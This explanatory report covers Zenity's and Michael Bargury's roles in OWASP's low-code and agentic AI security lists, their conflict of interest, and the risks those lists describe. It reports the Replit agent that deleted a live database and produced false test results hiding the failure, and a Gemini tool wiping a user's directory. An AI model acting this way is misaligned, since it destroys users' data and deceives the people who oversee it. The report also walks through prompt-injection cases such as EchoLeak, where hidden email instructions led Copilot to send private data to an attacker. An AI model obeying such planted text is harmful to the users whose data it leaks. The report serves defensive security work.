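# Zenity and Michael Bargury's work on OWASP's low-code and agentic AI security projects

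## OWASP, Zenity and who held which role

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its short ranked lists of risks, each called a Top 10. Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Israeli security company Zenity, led the Low-Code Top 10, which covers applications that people build with little or no programming. He and several colleagues later worked on OWASP's guidance for AI agents, including the December 2025 Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the Agentic Top 10). Zenity sells software to protect against the risks these lists describe, so it matters what each person did and who employed them.

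### What a Top 10 is

The original list covers web applications. OWASP calls it an "awareness document" for developers and says it represents a broad consensus about the most critical risks. Later lists use the same format for other technologies. An entry typically covers a risk, how it arises, a few possible attacks and ways to prevent them. Security teams use the lists mainly to decide what to look at first.

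The rankings rest largely on professional judgment. For the lists on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), hundreds of practitioners gave their views on what mattered most. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the 2026 edition was the first to test those views against records of incidents. The leaders of the Agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the list went through a public draft and thousands of comments. The low-code project was more informal. Anyone could propose a change through the code-sharing site GitHub, and OWASP told volunteers on the project page that they did not have to be security experts.

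None of this has the force of law. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents and defences against them, opens with a notice that it offers general information and no legal advice. A product also can't pass or fail a Top 10 as it can a technical standard. OWASP has separate documents for that purpose. Its *Project Leaders* page includes an Application Security Verification Standard, which sets out requirements for designing, developing and testing web applications. Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced a voluntary "Adoption Challenge", with certification among its rewards, for organisations that put the Agentic Top 10 into practice.

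In a 2026 post for Zenity, Rock Lambros, who runs the company's AI standards work, similarly contrasts OWASP's "community-driven guidance" with the specifications of the Coalition for Secure AI. The coalition is an industry body with formal governance, and every sponsoring company has an equal vote on its official documents.

### Low-code, agents and planted instructions

A low-code platform lets someone build an application through a graphical interface instead of writing code. An office worker can use one to connect a customer database to a form and share the result with colleagues the same afternoon. These applications often run under their maker's own login, and this is the first item on Bargury's list.

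An agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. The tools might search a mailbox, query a database or run code. Many agents also keep a memory, for a single session or much longer.

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. OWASP's threat guide gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for a summary of recent email. One of the messages contains instructions for the assistant, which then uses its tools to send data out instead of doing what the user asked. The attacker only has to send an email and doesn't need the user's password.

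### Zenity and Bargury

Zenity started in low-code security and moved to agents, according to its investor Intel Capital in *Zenity Raises $38M Series B Funding Round to Secure Agentic AI*. Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*, reports that by August 2026 the company had 230 employees, with research in Tel Aviv and operations in New York, and had just raised another $125 million. Zenity says its product monitors agents in real time and can block or alter actions that drift from an agent's purpose. Bargury's co-founder, Ben Kliger, is chief executive.

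Before Zenity, Bargury headed security product efforts at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, focusing on connected devices, APIs and infrastructure as code, according to his SANS speaker profile, *Michael Bargury*. The profile also lists him as leader of OWASP's low-code project and a writer on the subject for the trade publication Dark Reading.

### Who did what

A credit on an OWASP document can reflect a great deal of influence or very little. Leaders normally set a project's scope and have the final say on its text. Core contributors do much of the writing, and an entry lead is responsible for one item on a list. Reviewers comment on drafts but don't write them, though a good objection may change a lot. Sponsors help pay for running costs and publicity. OWASP's threat guide also has a category of "supporters", including Zenity, that lend resources and expertise.

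Bargury, of Zenity, led the Low-Code Top 10. OWASP's page lists him first among five contributors and names Zenity as the project's only supporter. The list has no obvious launch date, but it was in circulation by August 2023, when *Top 10 Low-Code/No-Code Risks and How To Secure Rapid Development* (Doerrfeld, 2023) was published.

Zenity had a smaller part in the Agentic Top 10. John Sotiropoulos, then of the technology company Kainos, chaired the work and Keren Katz co-led it. Bargury was one of eleven members of an expert review board. Kayla Underkoffler, Zenity's director of AI security and policy advocacy, led the first entry, ASI01, on attackers redirecting an agent to their own ends. That credit comes from Underkoffler's own account in Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Lambros holds Zenity's most senior role in any of the recent lists, as co-lead of the Top 10 for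 LLM Applications (the LLM Top 10). The source for the co-lead role is OWASP's profile page *Rock Lambrose*, which misspells the surname in its title.

| Date | Person | Employer at the time | Role | Credited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2023 | Michael Bargury | Zenity | Leader, Low-Code Top 10 | SANS |
| 2025 | Tamir Ishay Sharbat | Zenity | Core contributor, *Agentic AI* threat guide | OWASP |
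| 2025 | Kayla Underkoffler | Zenity | Core contributor, *Agentic AI* threat guide | OWASP |
| 2025 | Rock Lambros | RockCyber | Contributor, *Agentic AI* threat guide | OWASP |
| December 2025 | Kayla Underkoffler | Zenity | Entry lead for ASI01, Agentic Top 10 | Zenity |
| December 2025 | Michael Bargury | Zenity | Expert review board, Agentic Top 10 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Chris Hughes | Aquia | Expert review board, Agentic Top 10 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
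| December 2025 | Keren Katz | Tenable | Co-lead, Agentic Top 10 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
| By December 2025 | Michael Bargury | Zenity | Co-lead, AIVSS (OWASP's severity scoring scheme for AI systems) | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Rock Lambros | Zenity | Co-lead, LLM Top 10 (2026 edition) | OWASP |

### Katz, Lambros and Hughes

Zenity's later publicity blurs some of these affiliations. Lambros's 2026 post says that "Zenity's own Keren Katz" co-led the Agentic Top 10, which looks like a mistake. In its launch release of 10 December 2025, OWASP (2025) lists Katz as senior group manager of AI security at Tenable, another security company. The threat guide lists Katz under Apex Security AI, but this was evidently out of date. According to The Org's *Keren Katz*, Katz belonged to the founding team of Apex, which Tenable acquired. Even if Katz has since moved to Zenity,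 the work on the Top 10 took place at Tenable.

Lambros and Hughes both joined Zenity, probably in the first half of 2026, though the exact dates are unclear. The December release lists Lambros as founder and chief executive of the consultancy RockCyber, and Hughes as co-founder and chief executive of the firm Aquia. A month later, a slide deck by Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, showed the review board again, with Bargury as Zenity's chief technology officer and Hughes only as an author and podcast host. The post that names Lambros as Zenity's representative on the Coalition for Secure AI's board, with Hughes as his backup, mentions the RSA Conference of March 2026, so it dates from then or later. Lambros's joining date is less certain because his OWASP profile lists the Zenity and RockCyber jobs together, and the two may have overlapped for longer than the credits suggest.

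Zenity had one seat on the Agentic Top 10's review board when the list came out, as far as the documents show, and later hired the holder of another. A Zenity webinar notice lists Bargury, Hughes and Underkoffler together, each with a Zenity title and a credit on the Agentic Top 10, so a reader would naturally conclude that Zenity had two seats at the time.

Zenity's link to the LLM Top 10 also depends on the edition. Lambros co-led the 2026 edition with the project's founder, Steve Wilson, and Bargury contributed a supporting quotation to the September release from OWASP (2026). Wilson was project lead for the 2025 edition. Lambros discussed that edition with Sandy Dunn, another OWASP contributor, on ITSPmagazine's podcast *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, but OWASP still listed Lambros's affiliation as RockCyber in December 2025. So there is no sign of Zenity in the leadership of the 2025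 edition. The leadership credits do not show whether any Zenity staff were among the many ordinary contributors.

### The conflict of interest

Zenity has helped write OWASP's lists of security problems, and it sells products meant to address those problems. This need not involve bad faith. People who work mainly on one kind of failure tend to think it is the most important kind, and a company that monitors agents as they run will mostly find risks that such monitoring can catch.

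Zenity's marketing shows its commercial interest in the lists. Underkoffler's post on the company's site goes through the Agentic Top 10 entry by entry, repeatedly presents Zenity's product as part of the remedy, and calls the list "a moment of confirmation" for the company. Under ASI01, the entry Underkoffler led, the post says that defenders need runtime analysis of an agent's intent. This is Zenity's interpretation of the entry, and it is very close to how Kliger described the product to Gordon. Lambros, writing for Zenity about the 2026 LLM Top 10, presents the company as the platform built for the problem the list describes.

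Lambros writes even more frankly, in a post on the Coalition for Secure AI, that a record of standards work "gives a security vendor's guidance weight" with buyers. The investor Intel Capital mentioned Zenity's leadership and co-sponsorship of the low-code list when it explained why the company was well placed to grow.

OWASP's defenders can reasonably point out that the threat guide's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, so Zenity's competitors can build on the same text. Many of those competitors also helped produce the agentic guidance. The December release lists input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and includes endorsements from rivals such as Lasso Security and Palo Alto Networks. The review board included Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, and Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier of the Alan Turing Institute,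 Britain's national institute for AI. Under OWASP's rules for its generative AI work, sponsors "do not receive special governance considerations".

The rule stops a company from buying influence with sponsorship money, but a company that gives nothing can still greatly influence a document by employing the people who write it. Zenity's influence came through employees who led projects and wrote and reviewed documents.

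Zenity's limited share of the roles is a better safeguard, at least for the agentic work. Two of the threat guide's twelve core contributors came from Zenity, the same number as from SAP and from Intuit. None of the three people who signed the Agentic Top 10's launch post as its leaders worked at Zenity. The company would have found it hard to skew that list towards its own product without a competitor noticing, although leading the first entry gave it real influence.

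The vendors all gain if buyers come to believe that agents need a new category of security tool, so involving many vendors cannot correct for that bias. Underkoffler's post welcomes the list as formal recognition of such a category, and in the December release the security company HUMAN used its endorsement to promote its own product for governing agents. Reviewers with nothing to sell are a better check on this bias than the hundred contributors, but only a few of the eleven reviewers are in that position.

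The reply hardly works for the Low-Code Top 10. The project's page credits five people and no outside review board, and it still included a request for data on how common the vulnerabilities were. Two of the five had some reason to push back. Ory Segal worked for Palo Alto Networks, a competitor in security, and Don Willits worked for Microsoft, which sells a major low-code platform and would not have wanted the dangers exaggerated. But the leader and the only named backer came from the same company.

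The project has since become the Citizen Development Top 10, which also covers AI-assisted coding and agents. OWASP credits two contributors, Underkoffler and Shauna Rathbun, and five reviewers, including Bargury. The list's entry on account impersonation cites four references, three of them by Bargury or Zenity. The entry on authorization misuse cites two, both by Bargury, one of which appeared on Zenity's blog. These warnings may well be correct, but very little of the support for them comes from anyone else, so readers have to judge them by the mechanism they describe.

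## Low-code applications that run on someone else's identity

A new employee can wait more than a month for full access to company data. A new application needs separate approval, typically from the maker's manager, that person's manager and the team that owns the data. Many companies withdraw this approval every few months unless someone requests it again. Low-code platforms let people skip this process. As Bargury (2022) explains in *Credential Sharing as a Service*, one of several columns he wrote for Dark Reading that year, a business user can build an application that runs on their own login. The company's other systems then treat everyone who runs it as its maker.

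Bargury had raised the problem shortly before, in *Why So Many Security Experts Are Concerned About Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (2022). In a survey he discussed there, 32% of respondents worried that nobody governed how these applications accessed and used their data. He added that useful business applications often store their data in the maker's own Dropbox or OneDrive account.

### How an application borrows a login

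The problem starts with OAuth, the standard behind the pop-up window where a user lets one service access their account on another. The user can give consent to the application itself, which then gets its own identity, or let the application act on their behalf while they are using it. Many services offer only the second option, which doesn't work for an application that has to run when no user is present.

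As a workaround, engineers have the application log in as a user once, save the authentication token (data proving that the login took place) and keep using it after the user has left. Tokens are supposed to expire too quickly for this to work, but Bargury writes that most services issue tokens valid for 12 months. In a low-code application, the saved token usually belongs to the maker.

The platform stores the token or password in an object called a connection. The application can use the connection to read staff records or delete a Slack channel, for example. The maker can share the connection with a colleague or the entire company, on some platforms by ticking a box. Sharing the application sometimes shares the connection too, without notifying anyone. An employee invited to submit an expense report could then open the database holding everyone's reports.

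In *Watch Out for User Impersonation in Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (2022), Bargury describes how such an application went wrong at a multinational consumer company. "Jane", in customer care, built an application that showed employees the history of customers whose cases they were handling. The employees had no access to the customer database, so Jane logged in, embedded the session in the application, and restricted each user to their own cases. Within a month hundreds of people were using it, and the security team received an alert that someone seemed to be copying the whole database from addresses across the company, always under Jane's name.

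The company shut the application down, and Jane rebuilt it so that each query ran under the user's own identity. Two weeks later the same alert appeared, again under Jane's name. Sharing the original application had also given its users Jane's connection. Several employees had found the connection and were using it to query the full database directly, thinking they were meant to.

Bargury says the case is real, with some details changed. Outsiders can't check it, but every step follows from how connections work.

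### The ten entries

The two faults in Jane's application correspond to the top two entries of the Low-Code Top 10. The last column shows where each entry went in the project's later list, the Citizen Development Top 10.

| Low-Code Top 10 entry | The problem in brief | Place in the later list |
|---|---|---|
| LCNC-SEC-01 Account Impersonation | The application runs on its maker's or a team's login | 2 |
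| LCNC-SEC-02 Authorization Misuse | Connections reach too many people or allow too much | 3 |
| LCNC-SEC-03 Data Leakage and Unexpected Consequences | Data leaves the organisation, or one change disrupts other workflows | 4 |
| LCNC-SEC-04 Authentication and Secure Communication Failures | Weak logins or unencrypted connections | 5 |
| LCNC-SEC-05 Security Misconfiguration | Unsafe settings, such as public access by default | 7 |
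| LCNC-SEC-06 Injection Handling Failures | Input that a database or other system runs as a command | 8 |
| LCNC-SEC-07 Vulnerable and Untrusted Components | Flawed or malicious ready-made parts | 6 |
| LCNC-SEC-08 Data and Secret Handling Failures | Careless storage of passwords, keys and sensitive data | 4, apparently merged with LCNC-SEC-03 |
| LCNC-SEC-09 Asset Management Failures | Applications that nobody owns or tracks | 9 |
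| LCNC-SEC-10 Security Logging and Monitoring Failures | Missing logs, or logs that expose sensitive data | 10 |

### Account Impersonation

OWASP's *LCNC-SEC-01* covers applications with an embedded identity, which may be the maker's account or a login that a team shares. Its main example is a simple database application, and the fault develops like this:

1. The maker logs in to the database, and the platform saves the connection inside the application.
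2. The maker shares the application with a colleague who has no right to change the records.
3. The colleague edits a record in the application, which sends the change through the saved connection.
4. The database checks the permissions of the account it sees, which is the maker's, and accepts the change.
5. The database log records an edit by the maker.

The colleague now has the maker's powers, and an investigator would suspect the maker first. Security specialists call a program that misuses its privileges for someone else in this way a confused deputy. This can cause trouble even when nobody means harm. In another OWASP example, ten people use an automated process that logs in as an administrator, so the company can't trace a mistake to the person who made it.

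OWASP recommends a dedicated service account that belongs to the application instead of a person. The log then shows the application's name, so the security team knows it exists and can monitor it. The team can also cut off the application's access without affecting the maker's. If the application only needs to display records, the account can have read-only access, and the database will reject the colleague's edit at step 4.

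A service account, like the maker's login, doesn't show which colleague made a change. OWASP therefore asks separately for an audit trail that identifies the person behind each action, and the platform or the application has to supply it. If the application needs to change records, it must also check who is allowed to change what, because the database will accept any change the service account is permitted to make.

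Someone also has to request the service account and get it approved, which brings back the delay people used the platform to avoid. This is probably part of why, as Bargury observed, few makers used service accounts.

Jane's solution was to run each query under the user's own identity, so that the log shows the right name and the database can apply each person's own permissions. But the application's maker can then misuse the user's identity. In OWASP's example, a developer shares such an application with an administrator, and as soon as the administrator opens it, a hidden step uses the administrator's identity to raise the developer's privileges.

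### Authorization Misuse

Authorization Misuse concerns how much access a connection allows and who can use it. In the later version of the entry, OWASP describes an analyst who builds an application to copy sales data into a spreadsheet. The analyst lets it read and write everything in the customer system because that is the easiest setting. A teammate clones the application for another purpose, and the clone keeps the connection. Months later the analyst has changed jobs, but several workflows still run on the analyst's account, and an attacker who finds the connection can alter or steal customer records. OWASP calls leftover connections like this one "zombie" connections.

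In another of OWASP's examples, this fault occurs without impersonation. An administrator connects an application to Bitbucket, a service that stores source code, through a service account, as the advice on impersonation recommends. But the account can open every repository, so any employee can use the connection to read code they aren't supposed to see. Impersonation can also occur without this fault, for example if a maker embeds their own login in an application that shows users only what they are entitled to see. The log would still be misleading.

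So a service account addresses one entry but may not help with the other. According to a summary on the trade site Cloud Wars, OWASP advises giving connections only to the users and applications that need them, and advises against storing refresh tokens (which renew an application's access) to keep that access going. Bargury also advises companies to turn off implicit sharing in the platform's settings.

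The two faults often occur together. The employees who found Jane's connection had far too much access, and they appeared in the log as Jane.

### The scores and the data behind them

The Low-Code Top 10 scores each entry on prevalence, detectability, exploitability and technical impact. Account impersonation (LCNC-SEC-01) scores 2 for detectability and 3 for each of the others. OWASP's 2017 list for web applications used the same four headings on a scale of 1 to 3, where 3 was the worst and a 3 for detectability meant that a flaw was easy to find. If the low-code list follows that convention, account impersonation is widespread, easy to exploit and severely damaging, and takes moderate effort to find.

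The order of the list doesn't follow the scores. Asset management is ninth, but according to the Japanese translation of *LCNC-SEC-09* it scores 3, 2, 3 and 2, a total of 10. The fourth entry totals 9 in the translated *LCNC-SEC-04*, and the seventh totals 8 in *LCNC-SEC-07*. Giving more weight to damage wouldn't explain the order, because all three score 2 for technical impact. The order must rest partly on judgment, and the scores may too. OWASP's *Methodology and Data* describes a call for prevalence data and real-world examples, followed by a draft and a call for reviews. It gives no formula and doesn't define how common a fault must be to score a 3. The project page still carried a request for prevalence data.

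Zenity had its own data. The notice for an RSA Conference webcast by Bargury (2023), *OWASP Top 10 Security Risks for Low-code/No-code*, advertises findings from a scan of over 100,000 applications in hundreds of enterprise environments. It calls the OWASP list new, so the list was out by January 2023. Zenity's abstract for a conference talk, *LASCON-No Code No Risk?*, mentions the same scan and describes the talk as showing how "most applications get identity, access and data flow wrong". An Ecosyste.ms copy of Bargury's index of talks dates that talk to October 2022.

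Zenity does not appear to have published the data. The index has slides, code and usually a video for the talks up to April 2023, but no dataset. Neither notice gives a count for any single risk. A scan that large could well justify a 3 for prevalence, but readers would need to know how many of the applications ran on an embedded identity and how Zenity chose the companies. The companies may not be typical if they were Zenity's customers.

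Zenity's later report, *The State of Enterprise Copilots and Low-Code Development*, lists authorization misuse, authentication failures, and the handling of data and secrets as the biggest sources of risk. These are the second, fourth and eighth entries in the Low-Code Top 10. Account impersonation, the first entry, isn't among them. It could still deserve first place if each case does more damage, or Zenity may have counted many embedded logins as authorization misuse.

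A press release carried by CIO Influence, *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security Vulnerabilities*, says the average large enterprise has nearly 80,000 applications and AI assistants built outside the usual development process, with roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities among them. Dividing vulnerabilities by applications and assistants gives about 62%. If Zenity calculated the headline figure this way, it is correct only if no application or assistant has more than one vulnerability. Otherwise, the actual share is lower.

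### The Citizen Development Top 10

The later list covers software made by "citizen developers", who aren't professional programmers but build applications on low-code platforms or with AI tools. OWASP's document has no clear publication date, but it cites a Microsoft page from September 2025, so it can't be much older than that.

Bargury had already linked low-code platforms and AI in *Enterprise Generative AI Enters Its Citizen Development Era* (2023). Microsoft had just announced Copilot Studio, which lets employees build AI assistants without code and connect them to hundreds of business systems. The connections work through user impersonation, as in low-code applications. The new version of Account Impersonation keeps the database example almost word for word and adds that coding agents may create or reuse service accounts without oversight. That weakens the standard remedy of using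 a service account, which helps only if somebody knows the account exists and limits what it can do.

The new first entry is Blind Trust, which means accepting what a tool produces without checking it. OWASP gives the example of someone who asks an AI coding tool for a script that grants read-only access to cloud storage. Because of an error, the script grants full administrative control instead, but it runs normally, so the person deploys it. OWASP's companion sheet, *CD-SEC-01 Blind Trust*, traces this to automation bias, the assumption that whatever a tool produces must be right. It also warns against using whatever code is easiest to find and against treating a first draft as a sound foundation. The remedies are safe default settings, a library of vetted components, guidance inside the tools and a review before anything is deployed.

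This is sensible advice, but Blind Trust differs from the other entries because it describes a habit that lets other faults through. OWASP says it amplifies every other risk on the list. A company can't find misplaced trust by searching its applications, as it can with embedded logins. OWASP cites 2025 tests by the security company Veracode in which AI models introduced a known vulnerability in 45% of cases. The tests support the warning about unchecked code from the models of that time, though they don't measure how often people fail to check it.

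The other nine entries cover all ten old ones, mostly under the same names, but without the four scores. OWASP adds three examples under the heading "When Risks Become Reality": the Veracode research; a 2021 leak of about 38 million records through Microsoft Power Apps, where a privacy setting was off by default; and a database that the app builder Passion.io left open in 2025. None involves an embedded identity, so the published case for Account Impersonation still rests mainly on how the platforms work and on Bargury's story about Jane.

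Seven of the ten entries cite Bargury or Zenity in their references, and the list draws on five Dark Reading columns. All three sources for Asset Management Failures are by Bargury, while Blind Trust cites neither him nor Zenity.

Zenity staff helped write and review the new list, but its acknowledgements don't name a leader. Ziv Daniel Hagbi, whom OWASP listed as co-leader of the low-code project at its European conference in 2025, doesn't appear in them.

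OWASP seems to have stopped maintaining the Low-Code Top 10 without formally retiring it. Hagbi still recommended it to business users in 2024, in *Security for Citizen Developers*, and the project's page still invites contributions and doesn't mention a replacement. But the newer document describes itself as the same project with a wider scope, and there is no sign of a separate low-code edition.

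## Agent hijacking in OWASP's threat taxonomy and Agentic Top 10

In Bargury's story about Jane, the people using the borrowed login were colleagues who already had the application. If an AI agent runs on an employee's login and reads email, a stranger can also use that login by planting instructions in a message.

OWASP uses the term "agent hijacking" in its threat guide, *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations*, first published in February 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists 17 threats, T1 to T17. In the Agentic Top 10, hijacking is the first entry, ASI01.

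### Hijacking in the threat guide

OWASP defines agent hijacking under T2, Tool Misuse. The agent takes in data that an attacker has manipulated, then does something its user never intended, such as sending files to a stranger. It uses only tools it has permission for, so ordinary access controls don't block the action.

Hijacking comes up again under T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, as a common way to redirect an agent's objectives. It usually changes both those objectives and what the agent does with its tools, which T2 covers. This overlap is probably why the taxonomy doesn't list hijacking as a separate threat.

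OWASP attributes agent hijacking to a "lack of separation between data and instructions". A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and any email or web page as one stream of text. Training makes the model more likely to obey the rules and the request and to treat the rest as material to work on, but nothing guarantees that it will. Databases once had a similar weakness, when programs pasted a user's input straight into a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the input separately, but there is no equally dependable method for language models.

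OWASP treats agent hijacking as an extension of prompt injection, the first entry in the 2025 LLM Top 10. An injected instruction might spoil a single answer from a chatbot, but an agent plans over many steps, so the same instruction can change everything it does afterwards. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time, and the agent drifts from its task while each step still looks reasonable.

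### The ten entries

The security vendor Fidelis Security calls the Agentic Top 10 the "fast-access version" of the longer taxonomy. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
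| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires or passes on access it shouldn't have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or other component is malicious or altered | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information misleads the agent later on | Gemini memory attack |
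| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts harmfully | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks". That claim is easier to accept for the six entries with an incident than for the other four, which Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides illustrate with scenarios instead of named cases.

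OWASP's material uses two names for the first entry, ASI01. It is "Agent Goal Hijack" in the list and "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos's slides use both "Goal" and "Behavior". "Agent Behavior Hijacking" is probably an older name left over from a draft, because it also appears in edits that a contributor began proposing to OWASP's public incident tracker in September 2025. The entry's definition, as review-board member Chris Hughes quotes it, covers an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways", so either name fits.

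### EchoLeak and the email summary

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The security company Aim Security found it, and it became public in June 2025. Sotiropoulos describes a variant that closely resembles the enterprise-copilot example in the threat guide:

1. An attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread.
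3. Copilot reads the hidden instructions and starts collecting earlier messages and attachments.
4. Copilot sends them to the attacker, using the employee's own permissions.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim only has to use the assistant normally, without opening a link or an attachment. In another version in OWASP's guide, the agent also delivers the summary, so the employee has no reason to suspect anything.

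Several entries on the list could describe this attack. ASI01 applies at step 3, when the task changes from summarising a thread to collecting private data. ASI02 covers the harmful use of the search and email tools. As Hughes quotes OWASP's definition, ASI02 applies only when the agent stays "within its authorized privileges", which Copilot did.

ASI06 covers cases where the planted message also changes the agent's memory. The guide describes a copilot that leaks data every time its user returns, because an earlier attack left an instruction in its memory. Someone would have to find and remove that false memory, since deleting the email would not erase it.

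ASI10 (Rogue Agents) covers an agent that has become the threat and keeps working against its purpose. Sotiropoulos compares such an agent to an insider. Repeated injections can produce one, so a hijacked assistant might eventually qualify, but a single bad email summary wouldn't be enough to put Copilot in this category.

Researchers also found two of the other cases in the launch post. Invariant Labs showed that text posted publicly on GitHub could lead a coding agent to leak the contents of private repositories. The agent reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Positive Security got AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, to run an attacker's commands and break out of the container meant to isolate it.

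In the Amazon Q case, somebody put a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon's programming assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it to thousands of developers. The prompt failed to run as intended. Bargury later reconstructed the timeline for Zenity's research site.

### When there is no attacker

If an agent misinterprets a user's request to tidy up some files and deletes the wrong ones, the failure fits ASI02 rather than ASI01, because nobody has redirected the agent. ASI02's definition includes using a legitimate tool in an "unsafe or unintended way" and gives the deletion of valuable data as an example. Underkoffler, writing for Zenity, also includes misinterpreted instructions under ASI02.

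Unlike the Top 10, which came from it, the threat guide has no obvious place for an agent that does damage without an attacker, because T2 covers only agents that attackers manipulate. In July 2025, Google's Gemini command-line tool misunderstood instructions about files and wiped a user's directory. OWASP's tracker lists the accident under T11, the threat of attackers getting an agent to run malicious code, though there was no attacker.

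An agent that pursues a harmful course on its own is harder to classify. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit case to illustrate ASI10. In July 2025, the software community SaaStr reported that Replit's coding agent, which it was using, had deleted a live database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Hughes quotes a definition of ASI10 that begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents". Nobody had compromised this agent, and calling it malicious assumes a motive that the incident doesn't establish. Sotiropoulos's slides use the wording "misaligned or compromised", which fits better.

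The threat guide classifies Replit differently again, under supply chain attacks. Yet OWASP blames poor separation between test and live systems, tools without a sandbox, and unchecked prompts, none of which requires a tampered component. The tracker uses T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, which seems the best match in the taxonomy.

Even T7 is inconsistent about whether an attacker is involved. In its summary table, OWASP says the threat arises "without direct malicious input", but the longer description begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection, and the copilot example depends on a planted instruction. The examples also vary in quality. In one, a drone in a military simulation reportedly treated an operator's abort command as an obstacle to its mission, but the US Air Force officer who told that story later said it was a thought experiment.

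The difference affects which defenses a company needs. Filtering incoming email could have stopped EchoLeak, but it would not have helped Replit's customer, because there was no hidden message to find. Keeping the agent away from the live database would have protected that customer.

### Zenity's own demonstrations

Sotiropoulos notes in his slides that people had reported email-based data theft through Copilot long before EchoLeak. Bargury was already working on the subject in 2024, when he presented "Living off Microsoft Copilot" at the Black Hat security conference and published an article warning that attackers could take control of Copilot.

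In 2025, Zenity's researchers demonstrated attacks on several more products. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*, the outcomes were:

- **ChatGPT:** access to a victim's linked Google Drive, and malicious memories that could affect later sessions.
- **Microsoft Copilot Studio:** agents that leaked entire customer databases.
- **Salesforce Einstein:** all customer communications rerouted to an attacker's email address.
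- **Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot:** assistants that could deceive their own users and steal sensitive conversations.

The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that the ChatGPT attack needed no action from the victim. In OWASP's list, ASI01 covers the attack's redirection of the agent, and ASI06 covers the memories.

These results are good evidence that the weakness affected products from several large companies. They don't show how often criminals use it, and Zenity chose both the targets and the tests.

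Neither the threat guide nor the launch post mentions any of these demonstrations, but the launch post gives at most one example per entry, so it is weak evidence of what the full list references. OWASP's tracker did list the Copilot Studio problem, at first without a link to whoever found it. almogbhl (2025), a GitHub contributor, proposed edits that credited Zenity Labs. The tracker classed the problem as privilege compromise and impersonation because the agents were public by default and didn't ask users to log in. Zenity used the term "AIjacking" in its title for the finding.

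Zenity later reported in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* that an attacker could create a new ChatGPT agent with an employee's identity and access to company systems. The agent could then steal data and impersonate the employee long after the initial attack. The victim had to click once, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Strictly speaking, this isn't hijacking, because the agent serves the attacker from the start. OWASP has a similar scenario under T3, Privilege Compromise, in which an attacker sets up a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials.

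Zenity has also contributed to MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP's guide refers readers to ATLAS for threats that aren't specific to agents.

### Do the categories overlap?

One planted email can match so many OWASP entries that the categories may seem arbitrary. OWASP's enterprise-copilot example covers eleven threats, and eight of the illustrations start with indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and finally to people trusting the agent too much, which a company could report as one incident or four.

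OWASP's own documents have the same problem. The Amazon Q case is a supply chain attack in the threat guide but an example of tool misuse in the launch post. The proposed tracker edits put ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce, under both ASI01 and ASI02. The totals for each category would therefore depend on who sorted the incidents, which is a drawback for a project that wants to base its rankings on them.

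Security teams need to know where to put their defences, and a single attack can call for several. The guide organises its threats around six questions about an agent, such as whether it relies on stored memory or works with other agents. Each question has its own set of defences, which OWASP calls a playbook. For the email attack, a team could check for sudden changes in the agent's goal, validate anything it tries to remember, and limit its tools. If the agent has no stored memory, the team can skip the memory check.

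This justifies a separate entry for memory poisoning, which needs its own repair, but it is a weaker reason to separate ASI01 from ASI02. OWASP recommends giving the agent fewer permissions in both cases, and the playbooks for T6 and T2 both start by restricting the agent's tools. The two entries describe different parts of an attack, but a team would take many of the same precautions against each.

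Some large companies seem to find the taxonomy useful. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Microsoft refers to it in its own work on how agents fail, and that products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to it or build it in. These references show that staff at the companies found the categories worth citing, but not that the defences worked. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also say that two companies used other OWASP work. NVIDIA drew on the threat modelling guide, and GoDaddy adopted a proposal for naming agents.

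### Soft and hard boundaries

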